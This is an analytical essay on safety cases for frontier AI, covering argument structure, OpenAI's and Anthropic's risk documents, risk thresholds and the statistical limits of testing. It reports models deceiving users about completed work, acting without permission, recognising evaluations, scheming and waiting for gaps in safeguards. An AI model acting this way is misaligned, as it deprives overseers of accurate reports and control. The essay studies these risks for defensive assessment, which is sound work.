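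The developer also has to decide what belongs to the system. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers draw a boundary, usually around the parts the designer controls. If the boundary is too tight, nobody addresses some risks, and if it is too wide, the designer is responsible for things it cannot change. Engineers then argue that the system is safe under stated conditions and, usually, when people use it as intended. A safety case for a frontier model cannot assume intended use, because misuse is one of the main harms at issue.

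The top claim is supported by sub-claims, which together should be enough to establish it. For each step, the developer has to state the inference, which is the reason the sub-claims would make the claim above them true. The lowest sub-claims need evidence, such as test results, maintenance records or design documents. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence, change the system so the defeater no longer applies, narrow the claim, or admit that the doubt remains.

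A safety case can easily leave out the argument that links its evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI example in which the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rested directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Test scores alone don't show that a model that fails those tests would be unable to help with a different attack.

### A small example

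Suppose a developer finds that its model, M, could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. M is therefore above the threshold for biological weapons, and the developer still wants to offer it to the public. Its top claim is:

> Offering M through our online service for the next six months will raise the risk of a man-made epidemic by less than the regulator's limit.

The claim covers the current version of M with its current safeguards. It does not cover publishing the weights, and it no longer applies if the developer retrains M. The argument is that a would-be attacker must either get help through the service or obtain M some other way, so the risk stays low if the developer has closed both routes.

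| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| A. Blocking programs will stop almost all dangerous requests | 200 specialists each spent 20 hours trying to get dangerous help, and none succeeded | Outsiders may find a wording that the specialists missed |
| B. Every conversation passes through the blocking programs | Design documents and a check of the live service | Some group of users may have an exemption |
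| C. Attackers cannot steal the weights | An outside firm tried to break in and failed | A state may be more skilled than the firm |
| D. There is no other route to the harm | A list of routes drawn up by biologists and security specialists | The list may be incomplete |

The safety case is weakest where it infers sub-claim A from the specialists' failure to defeat the blocking programs. The specialists spent 4,000 hours trying. If M has 100 million users and one in 100,000 of them spends 20 hours trying to misuse it, those 1,000 people will spend 20,000 hours, five times as many. Anyone who succeeds can also publish the method. The test supports the claim that the blocking programs are hard to defeat, but it is much weaker evidence that they will last six months in public use.

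The developer could repair the argument by making sub-claim A about how quickly it finds and closes gaps in the blocking programs. Making a virus takes a novice months, so the programs do not have to be unbeatable if the developer can find and close each gap within days. The developer can test its speed by having a colleague introduce gaps and timing the response.

Real attempts at misuse also provide some evidence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, reprints a reply in which Amodei says that Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons, and that the blocking programs also stop so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them. This is good evidence that the programs catch the kinds of attempts Anthropic knows about, but no developer can count the attempts it failed to notice.

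Sub-claim B turned out to be false at Anthropic, though it looks like a formality. The company introduced its bioweapon filters in May 2025 but did not run them on conversations with contractors until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A reviewer who had asked for evidence that every conversation went through the filters, as well as evidence that the filters worked, might have found the gap months earlier.

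### Unable, prevented or unwilling

Developers have three main ways to support the top claim of a safety case for a frontier model. They can argue that the model is unable to do the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model would not try. Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out a version of this scheme in 2024 that also lets developers defer to trustworthy AI advisers, though the advisers would first need their own safety case.

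The inability argument is the simplest, since it depends mainly on capability tests. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. The researchers tested whether models could get around oversight and whether they could reason about themselves and their situation. They argued that a model that failed these tests was almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. A 2026 review led by Stephen Barrett found that the test evidence only weakly confirmed the argument's stronger claims.

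Evidence strongly supports a claim only if that evidence would be unlikely were the claim false. Suppose you think a model is equally likely to be able or unable to scheme successfully, and you test whether it can. An unable model would fail the test 95% of the time. If an able model would also fail half the time, because the testers chose poor prompts or the model held back, a failure raises your confidence that the model is unable from 50% to only 66%. If an able model would fail just 5% of the time, a failure raises your confidence to 95%.

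Stronger claims also go further beyond what the tests measure. A model that fails puzzles about oversight is probably bad at such puzzles. To conclude that it could not do severe harm inside a real company, you also have to assume that scheming there is at least as hard as solving the puzzles.

The inability argument fails by definition for a model above the threshold. If the threshold is the ability to guide a novice through making a virus, a model that has crossed it has that ability. A developer that treats the threshold as crossed because its tests could not rule out the ability is in nearly the same position, because it lacks the evidence an inability argument needs. The developer can still argue that the model lacks some other ability. For example, a model might hack as well as a skilled human but be unable to hide what it is doing. If the warning comes well below the threshold, the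 developer can also argue inability until the model gets closer.

The rest of the safety case concerns safeguards and the model's own inclinations. The safeguards argument covers both people misusing the model and the model misbehaving on its own. Containment guards against the model's misbehavior by limiting what it can reach, and monitoring lets people notice misbehavior and intervene.

For loss of control, the claim that the model would not try to cause harm is about its goals. For misuse, a person supplies the bad intention, so the claim is that the model would refuse to help. The evidence can come from the model's behaviour in tests, from how the developer trained it, and from attempts to read its internal workings. Bad behaviour in tests is strong evidence against the claim, but good behaviour is only modest evidence for it, since a model may behave well because it recognises the test.

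OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after a bad result that shows how useful such results can be. Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that, in tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. If it had behaved perfectly in the same tests, OpenAI would have known less about how it would act outside them.

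A model can cause a catastrophe by its own choice only if it tries to and the safeguards fail. The developer therefore has to estimate how likely the safeguards are to fail against a model that is looking for a way past them. That probability can be higher than the chance of failure at a random moment, because a capable model that intended harm would choose when to act and might wait until it found a gap. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model would try and a 10% chance that the safeguards would fail at a random moment. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1%, but if waiting for a gap raised the model's chance of success to 50%, the risk would be 0.5%.

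Both arguments become very weak if the developer publishes the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards and retrain the model to stop refusing. For a model above a biological-weapons threshold, the developer would have almost no argument left except that the world had become much better at preventing epidemics.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations, and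 the investigation of incidents of model misbehavior.

Several of the recommendations concern whether the model would try to do harm. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should clean their training data so that it does not reward cheating, and should penalise models that try to exploit the test environment. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels of recognition that would block further work. Other recommendations deal with containment and monitoring.

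These practices could supply evidence for many sub-claims, but a developer could follow all of them and still not have argued that the remaining risk was acceptable. A safety case would also need a top claim about the particular training run and a reason why the practices were enough for a model of that strength. The difficult part is inferring that the model will not cheat when it matters from the fact that cheating was penalised in training.

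The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to staff use or release. Feakins and colleagues had criticised earlier proposals that split the safety case by stage, because decisions in one stage affect the risks in the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which followed in November, describes a fuller system. The company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to outside users.

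OpenAI explains there how the argument should change between stages. During training, it relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". As people give the model more access, the argument depends more on the model's alignment, together with controls on the wider system. This order makes sense, since containment is easiest while nobody needs the model to do anything outside the laboratory. But it means that the argument relies more on the claim with the least secure evidence, that the model would not try to cause harm, just as the model gets more opportunities to do so. Before each move to a new stage, the case would have to state what OpenAI had learned about the model's alignment since the last review.

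Mowshowitz is unsure whether the guidelines would be enough but thinks they would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI carried them out in full. That seems fair, since a list of good practices is useful and OpenAI does not claim that it is a finished safety case.

### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August, comes closer to the form of a safety case. It examines three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The argument about misalignment is the most formal. It mainly concerns two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one that Anthropic calls Model 2, and it consists of eight claims:

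| | Subject of the claim | Anthropic's assessment | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models have strong covert capabilities | "Unlikely" | Unable |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | "Low" | Unwilling |
| 3 | Unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive | "Very unlikely" | Unwilling |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that depends on context | "Low" | Unwilling |
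| 5 | Safeguards prevent catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | "Likely" | Prevented |
| 6 | Safeguards prevent catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3 | "Somewhat likely" | Prevented |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could happen | "Sufficient" | Completeness |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose | "Low" | Unwilling |

Claim 1 is an inability argument about covert capabilities, so it can hold even for a model that has crossed a threshold for research or hacking. Claim 7 has the same role as sub-claim D in the small example. If it is wrong, the conclusion could be false even if the other seven claims are true.

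The most important step is claim 3. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about. Its low estimate of the risk from such a model therefore depends heavily on no such model existing. Anthropic says that experience with earlier models and its assessment of the models' alignment each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". It says that experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce misaligned models and an examination of how it trained these particular models each suggest only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

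None of the four grounds reaches "very unlikely" alone, so the conclusion depends on combining them, which is legitimate if they are independent. Suppose you begin with even odds, and each ground multiplies the odds against misalignment by four. Four independent grounds would give odds of 256 to 1, or a 0.4% chance of misalignment. If all four repeated the same information, the odds would be only 4 to 1, or a 20% chance. The real grounds fall between these extremes, and a reviewer's main task is to find out how independent they are.

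Earlier and current models alike may have seemed well behaved because they recognised tests. The experience with earlier models and the new assessment would then share a flaw. Kumari reports that Anthropic extends this worry to monitoring. Models may understand how people oversee them better than researchers believe, which would make it less certain that they cannot exploit the gaps. The same doubt would then weaken both the claim that the models would not try to cause harm and the claim that safeguards would stop them if they did.

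Anthropic states this limitation itself, along with three others:

- the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes;
- relevant abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models get larger;
- some misalignment that depends on context might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

These doubts are defeaters, though Anthropic does not call them that. The first directly challenges claim 1, and the last directly challenges claim 4. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, but publishing them does not answer them. A regulator would have to ask how much each one should lower confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic did become less confident overall, raising its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from very low in February to low in August.

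METR's reviewers agreed more with the conclusions of Anthropic's Risk Report than with its arguments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review for METR as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

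METR's review of the February report shows why the argument matters even when the conclusion is right. METR thought Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate, and accepted the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. People had been using the model for months by then, so this evidence could not have justified the decision to release it.

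### Would better engineering help?

Feakins and colleagues want developers to start much earlier, by listing the hazards at the beginning of a project and trying to eliminate each one. If the developer could not eliminate a hazard, it would reduce the likelihood or severity of the harm, then record the remaining risk and who had accepted it. For biological weapons, the developer cannot remove every relevant fact from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse and adds further protection for the requests that still get through. It also records side effects, such as a model that flatters its users because people rewarded agreeable answers.

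Any unfinished work would be assigned to somebody in a running list called a hazard log. Feakins and colleagues also recommend industry standards for each hazard, like those carmakers use. Their sample safety case begins with the goal that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They list two dangers under that goal, weapons and a model that hides its real goals, and ask for controls on each during development, in deployment and afterwards.

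This is good advice for problems that people can find by looking. A hazard log with an entry for every group of users might well have exposed the missing filters on contractors' conversations. The advice helps less with hidden goals. Feakins and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, used a training method to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and they suggest that a developer could record the rest as residual risk. But those rates come from tests. If the training also made the model better at recognising tests, some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use, and the developer would understate the residual risk.

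Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development, and that AI developers have been writing the wrong kind.

Westover (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Because auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements and the pressure to continue would be strong, he expects companies to carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". He would instead slow development directly, for instance by barring companies from using any model for AI research until it was six months old,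 while researchers developed a better science of risk assessment.

Westover also complains that safety cases prevent dangerous deployments but not other dangers. A company might invent a better way to train models and have it stolen without deploying anything. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this complaint because they apply before a training run continues. A safety case can also cover theft of the weights, as sub-claim C does, but a case about one model would probably not cover theft of a general training method.

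Westover's main objection is sound as a prediction about auditors who approve weak cases, but it does not show that a requirement for safety cases must be lax. If the law refused permission in cases of doubt, the same ignorance would stop nearly every model above the threshold. Westover also warns that such a system might pause development for too long and let an adversary get ahead.

### Who has to understand the case?

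The person deciding whether a safety case is good enough may not understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point out that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, because they could not have written it otherwise. Companies are now in more of a hurry, and AI can write a coherent document that no person has thought through.

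Their August 2026 proposal would make the decision-maker's understanding part of the evidence. The team would explain why the safety argument is coherent, what facts support it, and whether it fits with what other people know. It would also list its simplifications and justify treating each as close enough to the truth for this decision. In the small example, one simplification is that the 200 specialists resemble future attackers.

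The person who decides would then sign a statement that they understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and how the company has framed it. To back up the claim, they would have to explain each of these, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it, and revise their view when something changed. They would also list what they did not understand and say whether it mattered. An executive approving M might have to predict what would happen if somebody published, on a Friday night, a method for defeating the blocking programs.

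Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They started from Google DeepMind's safety case and had to reconsider its claims about oversight. Their questions included how long people would take to respond after detecting a problem, whether the AI might become more capable while the safety claim still applied, and what to do about code already in customers' robots. They concluded that a company in this position needs a safety case for the underlying model, which frontier developers do not currently supply.

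Tests of a decision-maker's understanding have been designed but not yet given to anyone, so nobody knows whether they work or whether busy executives would take them seriously. Executives might treat a statement of understanding as paperwork and have an assistant or an AI write it.

Anthropic's Risk Report already includes a review by Claude of the misalignment argument. An AI reviewer may find errors people miss. But Claude's approval would be weak evidence if it had the hidden misalignment the argument is meant to rule out, and it would not show that anyone at Anthropic understood the case. Barrett and colleagues suggest that it may be useful to know that people cannot understand a highly advanced AI. If nobody with the authority to approve a model could explain why it was safe, a regulator would have good reason to refuse permission, even if no reviewer had found a mistake in the document.

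## How low must the risk be, and can evidence show it?

A reviewer cannot accept or reject a safety case without knowing how much risk is too much. Hardly anyone has given a figure for AI. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds above which they would treat a severe risk as intolerable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, described the thresholds as still largely qualitative or based on capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 8% for defining its risk tolerance, because it never stated how likely or how severe a harm the company would accept.

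### A limit on what?

*Affirmative safety* gives sample limits for eight kinds of harm. The limit is 1 in 100,000 for four of them, 1 in 10,000 for two and 1 in 1,000 for the other two. If the eight harms are independent, a developer could meet every limit and still have about a 1 in 450 chance of causing at least one of them.

American regulators of rocket launches dealt with this problem by adding the hazards together. According to Koessler and colleagues, they used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They now set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total but lets a launch company accept more risk from one hazard if it reduces the risk from another.

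It matters even more whether a limit applies to a model, a company or an industry, and for how long. Suppose ten companies each release five models a year, and each model stays in use for two years, so that 100 models are in use at any time. The table shows the total risk if everyone uses their full allowance and the risks are independent.

| A limit of 1 in 10,000 for | Total risk in one year | Total risk over ten years |
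|---|---|---|
| The whole industry, per year | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Each company, per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Each model, over its lifetime | 1 in 200 | 5% |
| Each model, per year of use | 1 in 100 | 10% |

The public has most reason to care about the industry's total risk, but no developer can comply with a limit on that total by itself. A regulator would have to divide the limit, giving each of the ten companies 1 in 100,000 a year, and would have to reduce those shares if an eleventh company entered. The period the limit covers also has to suit the harm. Koessler and colleagues note that a yearly limit would fit the business calendar, but that somebody might take several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help.

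Many developers avoid absolute limits by measuring marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the new model and the risk at some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that a shifting baseline can hide a steady rise in total risk. For example, a company might let each new model add up to 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk left by its predecessor. If 20 models in a row each add the full amount, the yearly risk rises by 1 in 5,000 even though the company never exceeds its limit. European transport regulators also use a relative rule, but theirs requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones, so risk cannot build up this way.

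Regulators in other industries have mostly based their limits on risks people already accept or on one another's limits. Copying gives little guidance because existing limits vary widely. For accidents killing 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report limits ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. A few regulators have weighed costs and benefits. Shipping regulators measured benefit by company revenue and used airline data to work out how much revenue would justify one expected death. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since basic scientific discoveries may never show up in a developer's revenue.

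### "As far as possible" or as far as is reasonable?

The EU's AI Act sets no numerical limit on risk. It has special duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run power grids. The European Commission's *Article 9* text, as amended to July 2026, requires providers to reduce the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards) until it "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The article calls for tests against "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, but it does not specify who judges or how low the risk must be.

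The most capable general-purpose models come under separate duties, and developers can meet these by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, explicitly invokes the precautionary principle. A developer defines tiers of risk, mainly by capability, and explains how using them keeps the risk acceptable. It must allow a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements to the model, and people bypassing safeguards. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. It must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate".

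The code puts the burden of proof on developers, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers also choose the acceptable level of risk. They have to choose it in advance, which makes it harder to relax the standard for a model they want to release.

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, would have required providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible", which is stricter than a standard of reasonableness. Suppose an extra alarm on a medical device would cost £1 million and prevent an expected 0.001 deaths. HSE values preventing one death at about £1.65 million, so the benefit is about £1,650. A company that must reduce risk as far as possible would have to fit the alarm, but a company that must only do what is reasonable would not, even if it multiplied the benefit by ten.

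In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called the strict standard unworkable, and their best evidence came from medical devices. In 2010, the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers weigh costs roughly as ALARP does. The standards body then clarified that European law did not allow economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to put their economic analysis in a separate document, so companies still weighed costs but regulators could no longer see how.

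The strict standard has some merit, because companies can inflate their estimates of what a precaution would cost. But those estimates are harder to challenge if the rule leads companies to keep them private. Fraser and Bello y Villarino favoured the European Parliament's version, which would have made companies justify their decisions openly. They also wanted regulators and the people affected to have a say in what counted as acceptable.

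The final text is a compromise that fully satisfies neither side. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", a phrase that does not mention cost. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the duty as a form of ALARP. This reading is sensible, but legislators rejected a proposal to add reasonableness to this part of the article. Teichmann also notes that the Act has no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy.

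The dispute matters less for catastrophes, where even ALARP requires almost every precaution. A developer could meet either standard by taking every possible precaution and still have a 1 in 10 chance of causing a disaster. A rule for frontier models therefore needs an upper limit on risk as well as a duty to keep reducing it.

### What a clean record of tests can show

Suppose a regulator does set a limit. The most direct evidence that a model meets it would be a long series of tests without a failure. If each test has a probability *p* of failure and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an upper bound at 95% confidence, find the *p* at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

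(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, a developer who runs n independent tests without a failure can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. That bound is 1% after 300 clean tests and 0.1% after 3,000. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests, or about 4.7 million tests if one of them fails.

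A failure rate of one in a million conversations may still be far too high. If people have a billion conversations a day with a model, that rate allows 1,000 failures a day. If a single failure could cause a catastrophe, and the limit on the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year, the model may fail at most once in 3.65 × 10¹⁵ conversations. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ tests without a failure, which is 30,000 years of use at a billion conversations a day.

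Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined this problem in aviation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Showing that a system fails on average no more than once in a billion hours would require running 10,000 computers for 34 years without a failure. They concluded that engineers could not establish such reliability by testing, or infer it from the rate at which faults became rarer as programmers fixed them.

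In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that someone who knows only that a program has run for a time *t* without failing should put the chance that it will run for a further time *x* at about *t*/(*t* + *x*). After a year without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another year, and it takes 99 years without failure to reach 99% confidence in the next one. People usually know more than this, such as how carefully the company wrote the program. Littlewood and Strigini thought such knowledge could justify a modest claim, but not a claim that the risk of failure was close to one in a billion.

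### Why AI tests count for less

The rule of three assumes independent tests, but AI tests often overlap. A developer can produce 3 million prompts by having another model reword 3,000 situations a thousand times each. If the model being tested treats every wording of a situation alike, the developer has in effect run only 3,000 independent tests, and the bound is 1 in 1,000. Failures in use are not independent either, because every copy of a model has the same flaws.

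The tests must also be a fair sample of the model's future use. A developer can approximate this for ordinary requests by sampling past conversations, but it cannot sample attacks that people will invent after release. If one wording in 10 million defeats the safeguards, random tests will probably miss it, but an attacker searching deliberately may find it in a week.

Testers then have to notice the failure, which is harder when a model slips a subtle error into a piece of safety research than when a program crashes. If they catch only half the failures, the bound doubles.

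Finally, the rule holds only if the system behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. In AISI's tests, a Claude model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If only the other 4% revealed how it would behave unobserved, 3 million tests would provide only as much evidence as 120,000. If a model recognised every test and behaved well only during tests, no number of them would be enough.

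The effects of these problems multiply. If 3 million prompts amount to 3,000 situations, of which 4% are informative, and graders notice half the failures, the developer has the equivalent of 60 tests. The bound then rises from one in a million to 5%. Retraining the model can make even this bound out of date.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Since tests cannot reach very low probabilities, a developer has to get there by argument, and the argument may be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving its probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then:

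P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a safety case puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the case is unsound, and the risk would then be 1%. That possibility alone contributes 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000, so the total risk is about a hundred times the figure in the safety case. If the developer spent years refining its calculation until the estimate reached one in a billion, the total would fall by only about 1%.

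Assuming a 1% chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Another study found errors in about 11% of a sample of statistical results from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Most such errors would not overturn a paper's conclusion, but the researchers did not have to consider a system that might be trying to mislead them.

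Official risk estimates can be badly wrong, as NASA's was for the space shuttle. After *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Two of the shuttle program's 135 flights ended in disaster.

Ord and colleagues say an argument can go wrong in three places: the general theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculation. For AI, the theory is the weakest part. Nobody has a theory of what goals a given training process will produce that compares with the very well-tested theory of gravity used to estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth.

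Ord and colleagues applied their ideas to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) concludes that the upper limit on the collider's risk depends mostly on the chance that its safety assessment is flawed. But the physicists had a natural experiment, because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies with at least as much energy for billions of years. AI developers have no such record for models more capable than people.

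Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, for ordinary risks, an unsound argument might overstate the risk as easily as understate it. But when an argument gives a probability as low as one in a million, the true figure could be much higher and hardly any lower.

The formula also affects how a regulator should word its standard. Suppose it approves any model if it is 95% confident that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000. If the risk is 1% in the other 5% of cases, the average risk from an approved model could be as high as about 1 in 1,700. A limit on the average risk, including the doubtful cases, would be stricter and closer to what the public cares about.

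### Would a second argument help?

A second argument reduces the chance of error if it does not share the first one's flaws. Suppose two independent arguments both put the risk at one in a million, each has a 1% chance of being unsound, and the risk is 1% if neither is sound. Both are unsound only once in 10,000 cases, so adding the second argument lowers the total risk from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500,000. But if half of each argument's chance of error comes from a shared assumption, the total falls only to about 1 in 20,000.

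Independence is hard to achieve even when people try. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. The problem is worse when one AI model monitors another that learned from similar data. Developers gain more from using different kinds of safety argument. For example, disconnecting a model from the network limits what it can do whether or not it is honest, so an argument based on that limit does not share the flaws of one based on good behaviour in tests.

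### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it. This could provide evidence that does not depend on the model behaving well when watched. *Affirmative safety* suggests a test of these tools. Researchers would train some models to follow instructions and others to do so only when watched, then choose situations in which both behave identically. To pass, a developer would have to pick out the deceptive models, perhaps from a group of 100, by their internal workings alone.

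Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a simpler exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using interpretability tools, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke the model. The team that failed could only use the model as a customer would. The result is encouraging, but the teams knew there might be something to find, and the exercise covered only one model.

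Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model is deceptive, and a tool detects 90% of deceptive models while raising few false alarms. If the tool finds nothing, the chance of deception falls to about 0.1%. That is a useful reduction, but the risk is still about 1,000 times higher than one in a million. To reach one in a million, the tool could miss only about one deceptive model in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this would require researchers to test the tool on 30,000 deceptive models without a miss. They would also have made all 30,000 deceptive on purpose, and a model that became deceptive by accident might look different inside.

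### What a proof leaves out

A formal proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, so it does not depend on sampling. For neural networks, researchers have mostly proved narrow properties, such as that an image classifier's label will not change if the picture changes by less than a set amount. In 2024, *Affirmative safety* found few formal guarantees of safety for frontier systems. The size of the models is one obstacle, but stating what to prove is a bigger one. To prove that a model never helps anybody make a weapon, researchers would first need a mathematical definition of "helps" that covers every language, code and series of innocent-looking questions.

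Proofs work better for the ordinary software around a model. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. They assumed that the hardware, among other things, worked correctly. A developer might similarly prove that a sealed test system has no software route to the internet. That proof would not cover a technician who plugs in the wrong cable, or an employee whom the model persuades to copy a file.

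Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, modelling and calculation. A computer-checked proof nearly eliminates calculation errors but leaves the other two kinds. If the theory is 99% likely to be adequate, the model 95% and the calculation 99%, the argument has about a 6.9% chance of being unsound. Perfecting the calculation lowers this only to about 6%.

### Learning from staged use

A developer can also release a model gradually, so that real use becomes the test. This solves the problem of unrepresentative tests, but each expansion carries risk. After *n* uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 3/*n*, so a next stage with ten times as many uses could bring up to 30 failures. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone with no other evidence should give that stage only a 1 in 11 chance of having no failures.

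Staged use is therefore a good way to learn about failures that are small, visible and reversible. It helps with catastrophes only if smaller failures come first and people take them seriously. Before the *Challenger* disaster, shuttles had returned safely with damage to the seals in their booster rockets. *Affirmative safety* quotes Feynman's objection that such damage was a warning, and that surviving earlier flights did not guarantee the next would be safe. By the same reasoning, a developer should count a model's attempt to get around a restriction as a failure, even if no harm results.

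### Calculating confidence

Developers usually combine all this evidence by judgment. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, propose calculating it instead. They give each claim a degree of belief, a degree of disbelief and a degree of uncertainty, which add up to one. With *r* favourable pieces of evidence and *s* unfavourable ones, the usual formulas are:

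belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

After 98 successful tests and no failures, belief is 0.98 and uncertainty is 0.02. If a second team reports the same result from its own separate tests, the method adds the evidence together and uncertainty falls to about 0.01. If both teams relied on the same tests, the method averages their opinions and uncertainty stays at 0.02.

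Herd and colleagues also assign a degree of confidence to every inference. The assessor must judge how likely the conclusion is if the premise is true and how likely if it is false. A weak inference therefore lowers confidence in the conclusion even if the evidence for its premise is perfect. Doubts also accumulate quickly. If a safety case needs four independent sub-claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only 81%.

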